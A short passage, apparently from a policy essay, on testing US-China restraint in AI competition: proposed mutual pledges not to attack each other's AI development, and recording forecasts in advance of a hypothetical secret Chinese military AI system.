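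The talks that began after the September 2026 summit offer a more direct test. Mazarr has proposed that each side formally promise not to attack the other's AI development, a promise that would be easy to make if neither intended to attack. A refusal to discuss it would suggest that a government wanted to keep the option, though governments refuse such promises for many reasons, including distrust of the other side.

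A future surprise will be most informative if strategists write down beforehand how likely they think a threat, an alert or an act of sabotage is within a year of a particular kind of breakthrough. Then nobody could later claim to have predicted the outcome all along. The hardest test of restraint would be a closed Chinese system that American intelligence services discovered in secret, with reports that the Chinese military was using it and that it was improving faster than anything in the United States. Officials could not download it, count its chips or wait for an independent evaluation. If they still asked for more information and turned to export controls, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than anything that happened after R1.
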